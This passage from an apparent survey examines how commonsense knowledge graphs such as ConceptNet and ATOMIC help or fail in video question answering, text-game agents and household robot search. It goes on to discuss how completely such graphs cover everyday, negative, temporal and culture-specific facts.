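Without the video, Gemini with ConceptNet performed about as well as the models given only text. ConceptNet may record that flour is used for baking, but not when the cook in a particular video added it. Its facts were useful only when the model could ground them, that is, connect them to what was happening in the video. Scene graphs worked without the video because they already recorded what happened in it.

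As the bottom row shows, adding ConceptNet to the scene graphs lowered accuracy from 38.9% to 28.7% without video, and the score on recipes fell from 62.8% to 33.3%. With video, the combination didn't help, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Taluzzi and colleagues blame excessive or irrelevant information. Their filter probably contributed, since it checked whether a path suited a kitchen but not whether it suited the question. Results with ConceptNet were also worse when they expanded every object in the scene graphs rather than only those relevant to the question. For their competition entry, they used whichever method had worked best on each type of question and reached 44.2%.

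### How vision-language models changed the case for a graph

A year later, two systems without any external graph scored more than 20 points higher. *EgoAdapt* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reached 67.2% with Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, without further training. The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each category and, when the model was unsure, asked again with the options in a different order. Without the repeat question, the model still scored 57.2%. *Semantic and Visual Evidence for Efficient Long-Video Reasoning* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reached 65.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

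The newer systems improved greatly on the questions where ConceptNet had helped. *EgoAdapt* scored 88.0% on recipes and 71.7% on nutrition, compared with 64.6% and 38.0% for the 2025 competition entry. Nobody in these studies added ConceptNet to the newer models, so it might still help a little. But general facts about cooking have much less room to improve a model that already answers most recipe questions correctly. The probability formula gives another reason for caution, because a model that learned those facts in training has already used them in its estimate from the video.

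Structured records of the video itself have lasted better. Xu and colleagues had Gemini write a summary of each video, then a detailed minute-by-minute log of actions, ingredients and tools. They also stored the position and appearance of every object that a detector found. For each question, their system retrieves only the relevant entries and frames. This approach resembles the 2025 scene graphs. It scored 82% on questions about how a dish's nutritional content changes as the cook adds ingredients, while no earlier system in their comparison had passed 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a much stronger model than its predecessors, so the log explains only part of the improvement.

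*Never Look Back* (2026) separates the contributions of common sense and a record of the video more clearly by testing the same model with and without the record. On 2,400 HD-EPIC questions about where objects were and how they moved, GPT-5.4 scored 29.7% from the text alone and 44.6% with a memory built from the video. Without that memory, it scored less than ten points above guessing, even though it has far more general knowledge of kitchens than ConceptNet, because common sense can't determine which drawer a particular cook put the whisk in.

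An external graph still has the advantage that people can inspect and change it. Mahmud and colleagues value retrieval partly because it gives a system up-to-date knowledge without retraining, and they expect future systems to combine what a model has learned with explicit checks. For everyday facts, I think the checks are more promising than the updates. A dishwasher's purpose hardly changes, so a model's knowledge of it seldom goes out of date, but checking a model's output against a rule that a train has one driver can still reveal a mistake.

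## How a graph helps an agent choose actions

An agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a text game or a kitchen where it controls a robot. Each action changes the situation for its next choice. Facts about where things belong and what they are for can help the agent avoid many useless actions, but only if it can connect those facts to what it observes.

### From an observation to an action

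An agent that uses a commonsense graph repeats six steps. Suppose it has to tidy a laundry room in a game played through text commands.

1. **Observe:** the game's text mentions a washing machine, a clothes drier, a shelf, a bench, and a work table with dirty grey underpants on it.
2. **Link:** the program matches these phrases to nodes in the graph.
3. **Retrieve:** it looks up the nodes' likely places, uses and preconditions, and might find (washing machine, UsedFor, washing clothes).
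4. **Rank:** it scores every command that the game allows.
5. **Act:** it issues the command with the highest score, which at this point should be to take the underpants.
6. **Update:** it records that it is now carrying the underpants.

On the second pass, the agent can put the underpants in the washing machine and earn a point. The update matters because the agent needs statements that can become false, such as that the underpants are on the table, as well as lasting ones, such as what a washing machine is for. Many game-playing agents keep the changeable statements in a belief graph, which describes the current state of the world. *Playing Text-Based Games with Common Sense* (2020) adds commonsense inferences directly to this graph, so the agent can act on things that the game's text leaves out.

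### Tidying a house in TextWorld Commonsense

The laundry room comes from TextWorld Commonsense, a set of games built to test whether ConceptNet helps an agent put household objects where they belong. Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues introduced the games in *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020). They took the objects from websites that teach English vocabulary rather than from ConceptNet, and so avoided the circularity of CommonsenseQA. Ten people checked the places that the games count as correct and agreed with the games in 669 of 700 judgements. They also found 47 of 300 "wrong" places reasonable, so the games sometimes give no credit for a sensible move.

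Easy games have one object in one room, medium games have two or three objects, and hard games have six or seven objects in one or two rooms. The agent earns a point for each object it puts in the right place and has at most 50 steps. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its choices according to the points they earn. Murugesan and colleagues trained it on games with two-thirds of the objects, then tested it on new games with those same objects and on games with the remaining third.

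The agent retrieves ConceptNet links for all the concepts it has encountered so far. Murugesan and colleagues tried three retrieval methods: taking every direct link between these concepts, adding all their neighbours in ConceptNet, and keeping only the links between an object and a possible container. The last method worked best, probably because it brought in the least irrelevant material. A neural network then uses the game's text and the retrieved links to assign a probability to each allowed command.

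The table shows the average number of steps, followed by the share of available points. The ConceptNet word vectors, which draw on both ordinary text and ConceptNet, replace vectors learned from text alone.

| Agent | Easy, seen objects | Medium, seen | Hard, seen | Easy, unseen objects | Medium, unseen | Hard, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 17.6; 86% | 38.0; 74% | 49.2; 54% | 19.9; 79% | 43.7; 52% | 50.0; 27% |
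| ConceptNet links | 14.2; 89% | 34.7; 78% | 48.5; 51% | 19.1; 83% | 41.0; 56% | 50.0; 28% |
| Hand-picked ConceptNet links | 13.7; 92% | 29.3; 88% | 46.4; 54% | 16.9; 89% | 40.0; 71% | 50.0; 26% |
| ConceptNet word vectors | 11.8; 96% | 27.1; 85% | 44.2; 57% | 19.8; 81% | 34.5; 80% | 50.0; 29% |
| ConceptNet word vectors and links | 14.4; 93% | 25.1; 87% | 43.3; 45% | 20.8; 83% | 33.4; 71% | 50.0; 25% |

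In games with objects seen in training, the links saved agents about three steps at the easy and medium levels, though results varied by more than that between training runs. All the agents were slow compared with people, who came close to the minimum number of steps at every level, which is only two for an easy game.

In medium games, the agent with links and the agent without them both lost 22 points when the objects were new. A graph should help most with unseen objects, because it contains facts about things that the agent never met in training. The most likely reason it didn't reduce the loss is that ConceptNet seldom had the necessary link. Only 12.2% of the games' pairs of object and correct place matched a single triple. To get from "cap" to "hat rack", for example, a program has to go through "head" and "hat". Allowing three links would reach 66.1% of the correct places but would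 also bring in many wrong ones. Links picked by hand raised the medium score on unseen objects to 71%, so better retrieval would help.

ConceptNet helped the agent more when it was built into the word vectors than when the agent looked up links in it. With the vectors alone, the agent scored 80% in medium games with unseen objects, and adding the retrieved links lowered this to 71%. Similarly, for questions about text, training on a graph's facts often helped more than looking them up.

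Whether a graph helps also depends on when the agent receives it and on the type of game. In *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020) had earlier tested an agent in a kitchen with ten objects to put away. The agent did better when it received ConceptNet's links gradually, as it came across the objects, than when it received them all at the start. In a second set of games, where the agent had to find ingredients for a recipe, the best agent had a complete description of the game's current state and no commonsense graph. The game places ingredients at random, so knowing where people usually keep carrots doesn't help the agent find one.

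An agent's own experience can transfer to new objects better than ConceptNet's links did. In *Case-based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning* (Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues, 2021), an agent stores actions that earned points, along with the situations in which it took them. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored case and repeats that action with the current objects. In hard games, the agent with ConceptNet links scored 32% with seen objects and 19% with unseen ones. Adding stored cases raised its scores to 37% and 34%.

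A large language model can now complete these games without a graph. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of text games that includes TextWorld Commonsense. In its updated results, Claude Fable 5 averaged 100% on 16 short games, including TextWorld Commonsense, with one attempt of up to 100 steps at each game. The model's instructions contained no facts about households, so its knowledge of where things go came from training.

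### How KnowRob connects definitions to sensor data

Objects in a text game already have names, but a robot has to connect the word "cup" to a shape in its camera image and to a movement of its hand. KnowRob, developed at the University of Bremen, does this with an ontology, a formal set of definitions of kinds of things and the relations between them. The robot's control program sends KnowRob queries in a logical language. KnowRob can answer some from stored definitions, such as that a cup is a container. It answers others by running a program when the query arrives. For example, it could compare the measured positions of a cup and a table to find out whether the cup is on the table.

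The same language can describe an object from several points of view. A vision program might output an orange cylinder of type "cup", while the program that moves the robot's arm uses a description of a cup with a handle and a hand position for grasping it. Because both descriptions refer to the same entity, the robot can find the cup by its colour and pick it up by its handle.

*Generating Actionable Robot Knowledge Bases by Combining 3D Scene Graphs* (Nguyen, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) connects KnowRob to three-dimensional scene graphs. Unlike scene graphs made from photographs, these record each object's shape, mass and joints as well as its position. The data comes in several incompatible formats, so a program first converts everything to one. It then tries to identify each object. For an object named "cereal box", it sends the phrase "a cereal box in a room" to a tool that searches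 DBpedia for the matching entry, and it then follows links from that entry to other graphs. If the tool finds nothing, the program compares the name with a list of words from the ontology. A person can correct the suggested labels.

Nguyen and colleagues' system gets its general knowledge from SOMA, an ontology of everyday activities, and an extension that lists the usual parts, materials and uses of household objects. Experts wrote some of the extension by hand, and more came from links to the knowledge graphs ConceptNet and CSKG.

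Suppose someone asks the robot to prepare breakfast. KnowRob looks for objects that meet any of three conditions:

- the object is a breakfast food
- it usually contains a breakfast food
- people use it to eat a breakfast food

A cereal box meets the second condition even if the scene graph records no cereal inside it. This is a default inference, and it is wrong if the box is empty. To find out how to pick up an object, the robot checks whether the object is graspable or has a graspable part.

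In a demonstration, the researchers scanned the objects in a real room. The system then broke the request into fetching milk, cereal and a bowl, and tried the movements in simulation before a real robot carried them out. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this approach is more reliable than planning with a large language model, because the same query always gets the same answer. But that answer could be wrong every time, and they didn't test a language model on the task or report how often the robot succeeded.

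### Ranking actions by context

Knowing everything that an object can be used for still leaves an agent with too many options. Arii and Kurihara (2025), in *Proposition of Affordance-Driven Environment Recognition Framework Using Symbol Networks*, rank the options by context. Their knowledge comes from a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, but they turn it into a graph before using it. They had the model write many sentences about what "I" do with an apple, then used a parser to link objects, circumstances and actions. The length of a link is

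distance = 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of times the combination occurred. A combination that occurred once has a length of 0.99, and one that occurred 100 times has a length of about 0.37. The program ranks actions by the shortest path from what the agent has observed.

The top action was buying for an apple in a shop, picking for one in a tree, and slicing for one next to a knife. Arii and Kurihara also asked people which actions came to mind. The network contained 75% of these people's answers for an apple alone and 50% for an apple with a knife, but only 36% for a fallen apple. The ranking reflects what people do with apples in general, not an agent's goal. For example, the third suggestion for a fallen apple was "kick apple", which would be of little use to a robot clearing the garden.

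### Searching for an object

When a robot has to find an object, general knowledge can supply, for each location, the prior probability that the object is there. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities with records of past sightings and new observations.

Suppose a robot is looking for a mug in a home with three rooms. General knowledge gives the kitchen a probability of 70%, the living room 20% and the bedroom 10%. But the robot recorded the mug in the bedroom an hour ago. Suppose such a record is 12 times as likely if the mug is in the bedroom now as if it is in either other room. Multiplying the bedroom's 0.1 by 12 gives 1.2, and rescaling the three numbers to add up to 1 gives the second row of the table.

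| | Kitchen | Living room | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| With the record of the mug in the bedroom | 33% | 10% | 57% |
| After searching the bedroom without success | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The robot therefore starts with the bedroom. Suppose a search finds the mug 80% of the time when the mug is in the room. If the robot doesn't find it in the bedroom, it multiplies the bedroom's probability by the 20% chance of having missed the mug, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The kitchen is now the best choice, but the bedroom still has a 21% probability because the mug could be behind a book there.

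Distance can change which room the agent should search first. Without the record, the agent has a 56% chance of finding the mug in the kitchen (70% × 80%) and a 16% chance in the living room. If searching the kitchen takes four minutes and searching the living room takes one, the chance per minute is 14% for the kitchen and 16% for the living room, so it could be worth checking the living room on the way.

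*CMAR-search* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that combines the same three sources without calculating probabilities for rooms. Its general knowledge comes from a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, while the graph it builds describes one particular home. The language model sorts the furniture into areas by position and purpose, so a fridge, two counters and a cabinet might form a food-storage area, even in an open-plan room. For each search, the model chooses whether to explore further, open a door or inspect a whole area.

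Within an area, a formula chooses the next container to check:

score = 0.4 × nearness + 0.4 × similarity + 0.2 × Π(1 − Pₖ)

Nearness and similarity are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among the remaining containers. Pₖ is the similarity in meaning between the name of container k and the target, and the product covers all the other containers. Suppose the robot is looking for a mug and has two containers left, a nearby drawer with a similarity of 0.3 and a more distant cupboard with a similarity of 0.5. The drawer scores 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, and the cupboard scores 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, so the robot checks the cupboard first. The last term wrongly treats similarity as the probability of finding the target. "Coffee mug" and "coffee table" are similar phrases, but that doesn't make the table a likely place for the mug.

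Liao and colleagues ran 175 searches in seven simulated homes that the robot had never explored. A failed search scores 0 for path efficiency, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route taken. The figures given here are average scores multiplied by 100.

| System | Source of general knowledge | Target found | Path efficiency | Distance |
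|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 93.1% | 50.2 | 32.9 m |
| Nearest option first | none | 85.7% | 50.9 | 22.3 m |
| HIMOS | reinforcement learning | 93.7% | 48.5 | 35.9 m |
| ESC-Interactive | language model | 95.4% | 62.7 | 19.6 m |
| Language model given raw scene data | language model | 86.3% | 59.4 | 18.5 m |
| MoMa-LLM, rooms divided at narrow passages | language model | 92.0% | 61.9 | 12.9 m |
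| MoMa-LLM, rooms divided at doors | language model | 97.7% | 63.6 | 18.2 m |
| MoMa-LLM with CMAR-search's areas | language model | 94.9% | 76.1 | 8.9 m |
| CMAR-search | language model | 98.9% | 79.0 | 9.8 m |

Random choice found the target 93% of the time, so the success rate is a poor measure of common sense here, and CMAR-search succeeded in only two more searches than the standard MoMa-LLM. Its advantage is in efficiency. Most of that came from dividing the home into areas, since MoMa-LLM's efficiency rose from 63.6 to 76.1 when it used them. The container formula contributed little, because checking containers in random order lowered CMAR-search's efficiency only to 77.8.

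Memory made a bigger difference to success. In another test, the researchers moved an object after the robot had recorded its position. CMAR-search returns to the old area and checks the old container, then has the language model suggest other areas. It found 98.1% of the moved objects, compared with 83.8% for MoMa-LLM, which also started at the old position but sometimes stopped searching too early.

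The simulated robot received perfect information about what each object was and where its handles were, so these results don't reflect recognition errors. In a real two-room home, both systems found everything in ten trials of each task. CMAR-search travelled 8.3 metres on average in the unexplored home, compared with 12.6 for MoMa-LLM.

### When a true general fact misleads

A fact can be true of homes in general and wrong for the one the robot is in. Mugs are usually in the kitchen, but one household may keep them in a bedroom beside the kettle. An agent can learn where this household keeps them if it treats its general knowledge as a limited amount of evidence. Suppose it counts what it knows about mugs as ten imaginary sightings, with seven in the kitchen, two in the living room and one in the bedroom. After 20 real sightings in the bedroom, the bedroom accounts for 21 of the 30 sightings,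 or 70%, and the kitchen's share has fallen to 23%. If the agent counted its general knowledge as 1,000 sightings instead, the robot would keep going to the kitchen for years.

The tests above rarely include such households. TextWorld Commonsense gives points only for places that most people would choose, and Liao and colleagues moved objects only to places that suited them. Both therefore favour agents that follow general knowledge, so an agent could do well on them and still annoy people in a home with unusual habits.

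Other facts mislead because they leave out an object's current state, which the agent needs to check in the scene before acting. A knife is for cutting, but the robot shouldn't take it while someone is using it. Arii and Kurihara's network would still suggest slicing the apple, because its input includes only the objects' names, not who is holding them. Clothes belong in a wardrobe, but dirty ones go in the washing machine. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a robot has to reclassify food as waste once it has spoiled.

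A relation such as UsedFor also contains no geometry or force. A robot can know that a handle is for holding without knowing where to put its fingers or how hard to grip. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of handling a milk carton by its lid. The graph may record that the carton has a lid, but whether the lid will bear the weight depends on how tightly someone closed it and how much milk is left. Their system therefore keeps shapes, masses and joints in the scene graph and tries out movements in simulation. SayCan, a 2022 system that Arii and Kurihara describe, instead has a language model propose the next step and uses estimates learned in advance to judge whether the robot can carry out that step from where it is.

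## What the graphs leave out

A robot has to find out from the scene how tightly someone closed a particular milk carton, but a commonsense graph should supply general facts about milk cartons. A program that looks up such a fact often finds nothing. Raters accept about 90% of the triples in the best graphs, but they see only the triples a graph contains, so that figure doesn't measure how much is missing.

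### Why nobody knows how complete a graph is

The share of the relevant facts that a graph contains is its recall, also called coverage:

recall = true facts stored ÷ all true facts of that kind

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines recall for one query at a time, such as which countries belong to the United Nations. The UN has 193 members, so a graph that lists 180 of them has a recall of 93%.

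Recall, the share of true facts that a graph stores, can't be calculated for common sense because nobody knows how many true facts there are. Suppose a graph lists two places where bread is found, a basket and a pantry. It obviously omits a bakery, a toaster and a lunchbox, and arguably a duck pond. If the full list has ten places, the graph's recall is 20%, but if it has fifty, recall is only 4%. Razniewski and colleagues describe the same difficulty with hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it isn't clear whether going for walks or eating chocolate would also count as hobbies. They conclude that a graph can meaningfully be called complete only where relations and entities have clear boundaries, which few everyday relations do.

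Researchers therefore measure recall against something they can count, such as another graph, a body of text, what people say, or a set of test questions. These substitutes are incomplete too, so the result depends heavily on which one they choose.

### Overlap between graphs

The overlap between two independent lists can be used to estimate how much both miss. Suppose two people list things that belong in a kitchen. One lists 40 and the other 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second person found half of what the first did, so their 50 things are presumably about half of everything, which puts the total near 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, and Razniewski and colleagues describe versions for knowledge graphs.

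The method requires two lists that cover the same subject, with neither copied from the other. Commonsense graphs often don't meet these requirements, as Hwang and colleagues showed by counting how many of one graph's triples also appear in another.

| Graph | Share of ConceptNet's commonsense subset it contains | Share of ATOMIC 2020 it contains |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | 0.3% | 60.1% |
| ConceptNet, commonsense subset | – | 8.9% |
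| TransOMCS | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| ATOMIC 2020 | 47.8% | – |

ATOMIC 2020 contains just under half of ConceptNet's commonsense subset, mostly because its builders copied triples from ConceptNet. The original ATOMIC, which borrowed nothing from ConceptNet, contains 0.3% of the subset, and ConceptNet contains 0.1% of ATOMIC. These low figures are not good estimates of recall either, because ATOMIC describes social events and ConceptNet mostly describes objects.

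TransOMCS is a better comparison because it uses ConceptNet's relations, yet its 18.5 million triples include only 7.6% of the subset. All these figures are probably too low, since two triples match only if they use the same words after some light cleaning. Even so, each human-written graph contains many sound triples that the others lack, so none can be close to complete. Hwang and colleagues doubt that any hand-built graph will ever cover every situation a program may meet, which is one reason they proposed judging graphs by how well language models learn from them.

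### Text, people and test questions as yardsticks

One project that Razniewski and colleagues describe extracted statements from 1.2 million sentences in elementary science textbooks, Wikipedia and dictionaries, then looked for those statements in five collections, including ConceptNet. The collections contained between 0.1% and 23.2% of the statements. Text is a poor measure of common sense, though, because writers leave out much of what everyone knows.

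Asking people directly avoids some of this problem. In several projects, people said what came to mind when they thought of something, such as a lion, and a program searched the graphs for statements with similar meanings. It usually found matches for between 5% and 13% of the answers. The answers don't cover everything people know either, since someone thinking of lions will mention manes and roaring but probably not knees. But they cover the facts that come to mind most easily, which a graph's contributors might be expected to supply, so the low figures suggest that the graphs have large gaps. Some of the shortfall may come from matches that the program missed.

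Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable result in *CommonsenseVIS*, a study of a tool for examining the knowledge in language models. They drew 100 questions at random from CommonsenseQA's development set and retrieved ConceptNet paths of up to two links for each. A language-technology expert who was not an author judged that the paths covered the knowledge needed to answer 91 of the questions.

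That result depends on one person's judgement, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points. The larger problem is that the test is circular, because CommonsenseQA's questions came from ConceptNet triples. In Murugesan and colleagues' household games, which avoided this problem, only 12.2% of the correct places matched a single ConceptNet triple. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that 91% is far too high for questions from other sources.

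### Missing facts and facts out of reach

In each of the expert's nine failures, ConceptNet may lack the necessary fact, or the search may not have reached it. Test scores have the same ambiguity. Razniewski and colleagues point out that these scores combine what a graph contains with how well a system retrieves it.

Xin, Lieberman and Chin ran into both problems when they tried to improve a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence (*Revisiting the Prepositional-Phrase Attachment Problem Using Explicit Commonsense Knowledge*, 2021). In "John is playing the guitar with one string", the parser treated "with one string" as describing the playing rather than the guitar. Xin and colleagues used a program to search ConceptNet for direct links between "string" or "strings" and each of "play", "guitar" and "guitars".

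Four of the six searches found nothing. The other two found (string, AtLocation, guitar) and (guitar, HasA, strings), which were enough to correct the parser. A program that had tried only "guitars" would have reported that ConceptNet had nothing on the subject. All six searches missed (guitar, IsA, string instrument) because no stored link connected "string" to "string instrument". That triple's weight was more than twice that of either triple they found.

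For "John is playing the guitar with one finger", the program found only a vague RelatedTo link between "finger" and "play", and no link between "finger" and "guitar". Xin and colleagues treat this partly as missing knowledge. They searched only for direct links, so they may have missed a longer path.

Some facts missing from a graph would follow from others. Ilievski and colleagues point out that ConceptNet can't be used to infer that a barbecue could take place in a park, even if it records that people hold barbecues outdoors. The inference also requires the information that the "park" node refers to an outdoor place. Linking ConceptNet's nodes to a taxonomy such as WordNet's could make the inference possible without anyone adding a fact about barbecues.

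A missing fact has to come from a person, a text or a model, while a fact out of reach requires better matching or a longer search. Longer searches also bring in irrelevant facts. Xin and colleagues tried to solve both problems with a model that predicts a relation for any two words. It made the right choice for both sentences about John, but the relations it predicted were odd, such as SymbolOf between "finger" and "play". In a test on 48 sentences, their system was right 22 times, while guessing would be right about 19 times.

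### Thirteen kinds of knowledge

Counting a graph's facts by kind can show which kinds are scarce, even if nobody knows the graph's overall recall. In their 2021 survey, Ilievski and colleagues sorted the relations of 20 sources into 13 groups, which they call dimensions. They then used Ma and colleagues' method to turn triples from ConceptNet, ATOMIC and three other sources into training questions. They trained RoBERTa on the questions from one dimension at a time and tested it without further training.

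| Dimension | Example | ConceptNet triples | ATOMIC triples | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | – | – | – | 45.0% | 47.3% |
| Lexical | "foodie" comes from "food" | 704,000 | – | 49.9% | 49.0% |
| Similarity | "dish" can mean "food" | 255,000 | – | 61.4% | 53.5% |
| Distinctness | food is not drink | 22,000 | – | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| Taxonomic | a beverage is a kind of food | 244,000 | – | 62.6% | 52.2% |
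| Part-whole | a car has a sunroof | 19,000 | – | 63.0% | 52.6% |
| Spatial | butter is in the refrigerator | 28,000 | – | 63.3% | 53.1% |
| Creation | baking creates a cake | 300 | – | 49.9% | 47.8% |
| Utility | food is for nourishment | 69,000 | – | 67.4% | 54.8% |
| Desire or goal | people watching a film want food | 20,000 | 244,000 | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Quality | ice is cold | 9,000 | 143,000 | 65.7% | 60.0% |
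| Comparative | a car is faster than a bike | – | – | not tested | not tested |
| Temporal | food can cause indigestion | 71,000 | 346,000 | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Other | food has to do with refrigerators | 1,969,000 | – | 58.2% | 51.3% |
| All tested dimensions | – | – | – | 66.2% | 61.0% |

Some of the most useful dimensions are among ConceptNet's smallest. Quality accounts for only 9,000 of its triples, but training RoBERTa on quality questions raised its CommonsenseQA score by 21 points. Training it on a similar number of lexical questions raised the score by only five. RoBERTa had less to learn from the lexical questions because it could answer 90% of them before training, compared with 46% of the quality questions.

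Other comparisons in the table are less fair. There were only 304 practice questions for creation but over 300,000 for temporal knowledge. The tests also cover some dimensions more than others, since SocialIQA's questions come from ATOMIC, which contains only goals, qualities and temporal facts. Ilievski and colleagues note that a dimension may show little effect because the tests barely cover it. As in Ma and colleagues' original experiment, some of the gain probably came from practice at choosing between answers.

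### Sizes, quantities and negative facts

The comparative dimension has no triples in either column. Of the 20 sources, only WebChild, a graph extracted automatically from the web, states comparisons directly. It has 813,000 of them, such as "a lion is larger than a hyena". Ilievski and colleagues couldn't test the effect of these comparisons because the merged graph they used did not include WebChild.

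Suppose a robot has to put away a watermelon and ConceptNet lists both the fridge and the lunchbox as places for fruit. Without sizes, the robot can't rule out the lunchbox. Storing a size comparison for every pair of 10,000 objects would take about 50 million entries, whereas 10,000 approximate sizes would settle nearly all of those comparisons. However, triples have trouble expressing numbers, and many objects come in a range of sizes.

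Negative facts are even more numerous. With 10,000 objects and 1,000 places, there are ten million possible AtLocation triples. If each object belongs in ten places, 100,000 are true and 9.9 million are false. No project could usefully store all the false ones. Razniewski and colleagues call the set of true negatives "quasi-infinite".

Leaving out all negative facts causes errors. Suppose a graph records that a bowl can go in a microwave and that a metal bowl is a bowl. A program that combines the two will conclude that a metal bowl can go in a microwave, unless the graph also has a negative fact that blocks the inference. The open-world assumption, which treats missing facts as unknown rather than false, doesn't prevent this error, and it also keeps the program from answering "no" just because a fact is missing.

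A sensible compromise is to store the negatives that people would otherwise get wrong. Razniewski and colleagues give the encyclopaedic example of Stephen Hawking, who did not win a Nobel Prize, although people might expect such a famous physicist to have won one. They also describe a method for everyday concepts that finds candidate negatives by looking at a concept's neighbours in a taxonomy. If most kinds of bowl can go in a microwave, for example, the exceptions are worth storing. Language models can generate negatives too, but some are negative only in form, such as the statement that a coffee table "is not only used indoors".

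### Preconditions, order and duration

A program can use stored preconditions and hindrances to infer how a person might change plans. For instance, Hwang and colleagues suggest that someone who wants a cat but is allergic may get a tortoise instead. If the graph has no triple for the allergy, the program will still predict that the person gets a cat.

ATOMIC 2020's hindrances are obstacles to things a person might want to do, so they provide little information about processes that nobody intends. A program may include the fact that a puddle freezes on a cold night but not the fact that road salt can prevent this, so it may predict ice on a salted road.

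The graphs have many facts about the order of events, but ConceptNet and ATOMIC have no relation for how long events take. Suppose someone puts a cake in the oven and the doorbell rings a minute later. A graph might record that baking comes before eating, but a program also needs a rough baking time to infer that the cake isn't ready.

Even facts about order can be hard to use. ConceptNet gives cooking as the first part of eating, while COMET generates opening one's mouth. Both are reasonable, but the first describes a whole meal and the second a single bite. A robot helping someone who can't hold a spoon needs the second, but the triple doesn't indicate which kind it is.

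### How typical an outcome is

Many inferences depend on whether an event is normal or merely possible. Suppose a friend says, "Anahita thanked her boss. And hey, guess what, she meant it!" A listener may conclude that Anahita usually doesn't mean it, because otherwise her sincerity would not be worth mentioning. A program can draw this conclusion only if it knows that people who thank their boss normally mean it.

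Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied such inferences in *Hey, guess what* and needed everyday events, each with one typical and one atypical follow-up. For thanking a boss, the typical follow-up was that the person meant it, and the atypical one was that the person was in tears. They had hoped to take these sets from ATOMIC's before-and-after pairs, but too few of the pairs contained a suitable typical follow-up. Murder was quite common in the graph, and other pairs stated the obvious, such as that someone who takes advice has been given some. ATOMIC also wasn't designed to provide one follow-up of each kind for the same event.

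Chi and colleagues therefore used ATOMIC only for opening events. GPT-4o wrote most of the follow-ups, and people checked and corrected many of them. Typicality was still hard to judge. When other people rated the 2,330 new sets, they found the "typical" follow-up more likely than the "atypical" one in 80% of sets. But in only 36% did most raters call the typical follow-up likely and the atypical one unlikely. A single label for each triple would hide much of this disagreement.

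The murders suggest that ATOMIC's contents don't follow the frequency of events in life. Sap and colleagues took many of its events from stories and books, where violence is common. Rare, dull events are more likely to be missing, such as a fridge door that won't close because the floor has sunk. A program with no entry for the sunken floor may keep pushing the door. Such events matter a lot together, even though each one seldom does. If a household robot could meet 1,000 kinds of mishap, each with a one in 10,000 chance on any day, it would meet one about every ten days.

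### Languages and cultures

Chi and colleagues recruited only people in the United States because their material mentioned things like Thanksgiving and Home Depot, an American chain of hardware shops. A program that relies on such a graph may make poor inferences about people in other countries. Given that an Indonesian couple have become engaged, it may predict the steps of an American wedding. Translating the triples into Indonesian wouldn't help, because the customs differ.

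In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap by extracting a graph from GPT-4o for China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. They chose 65 subjects from daily life, including food, weddings, funerals and traditional games. For each subject and country, GPT-4o wrote if-then triples with five relations similar to ATOMIC's. It then filled in the steps between linked actions and suggested what would happen next, repeating this expansion three times. A program merged new actions with existing ones when their meanings were very similar.

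They did this in English and in each country's main language. After removing duplicates and badly formed entries, they had 37,363 English triples and 16,709 in the other languages. Two native speakers from each country then judged samples of the triples and the longer chains made from them. The table shows the average share of "yes" answers.

| Country and language | Specific to the country | Correct | Coherent chain |
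|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 40.0% | 96.6% | 82.9% |
| China, English | 80.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% |
| China, Chinese | 59.1% | 85.2% | 59.9% |
| Egypt, English | 56.9% | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4% | 82.8% | 89.9% |
| Japan, English | 72.7% | 88.3% | 42.9% |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0% | 81.0% | 72.2% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1% | 70.7% | 73.9% |

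Most of the triples were correct, but many could have described almost any country. In the Arabic version, the most extreme case, 83% were correct but only 13% were specific to Egypt. Tonga and colleagues conclude that English is the better language for extracting cultural knowledge from such models. The table supports this for correctness and, except in Indonesia, for specificity, but not for chains. Across the four countries with two versions, the chains averaged 70% in English and 72% in the local languages.

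They then gave a dozen smaller models parts of the graph to use while answering questions about Indonesian and Arab customs. Triples in the local language raised average accuracy by 1.0 points on the Indonesian questions and 0.4 points on the Arab ones. Chains in the local language raised the Indonesian average by 1.2 points but lowered the Arab average, as did English triples and chains. Results for individual models varied far more. With the same Arabic triples, one model rose from 49.3% to 59.6% and another fell from 57.3% to 42.9%. Several others stayed near 33%, the score expected from guessing, so their results are weak evidence about the graph. The Arab questions also cover 13 countries, of which the graph covers only Egypt, so some of the retrieved triples may have described the wrong country's customs.

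The graph helped more with writing. Three models wrote short English stories set in China, Egypt and Indonesia, with and without a chain from the graph. Human raters scored each story from 1 to 10 on how well it reflected the country's customs. The chains raised this score for every model and country, by about 1.1 points on average. Results for stories in the local languages were less consistent.

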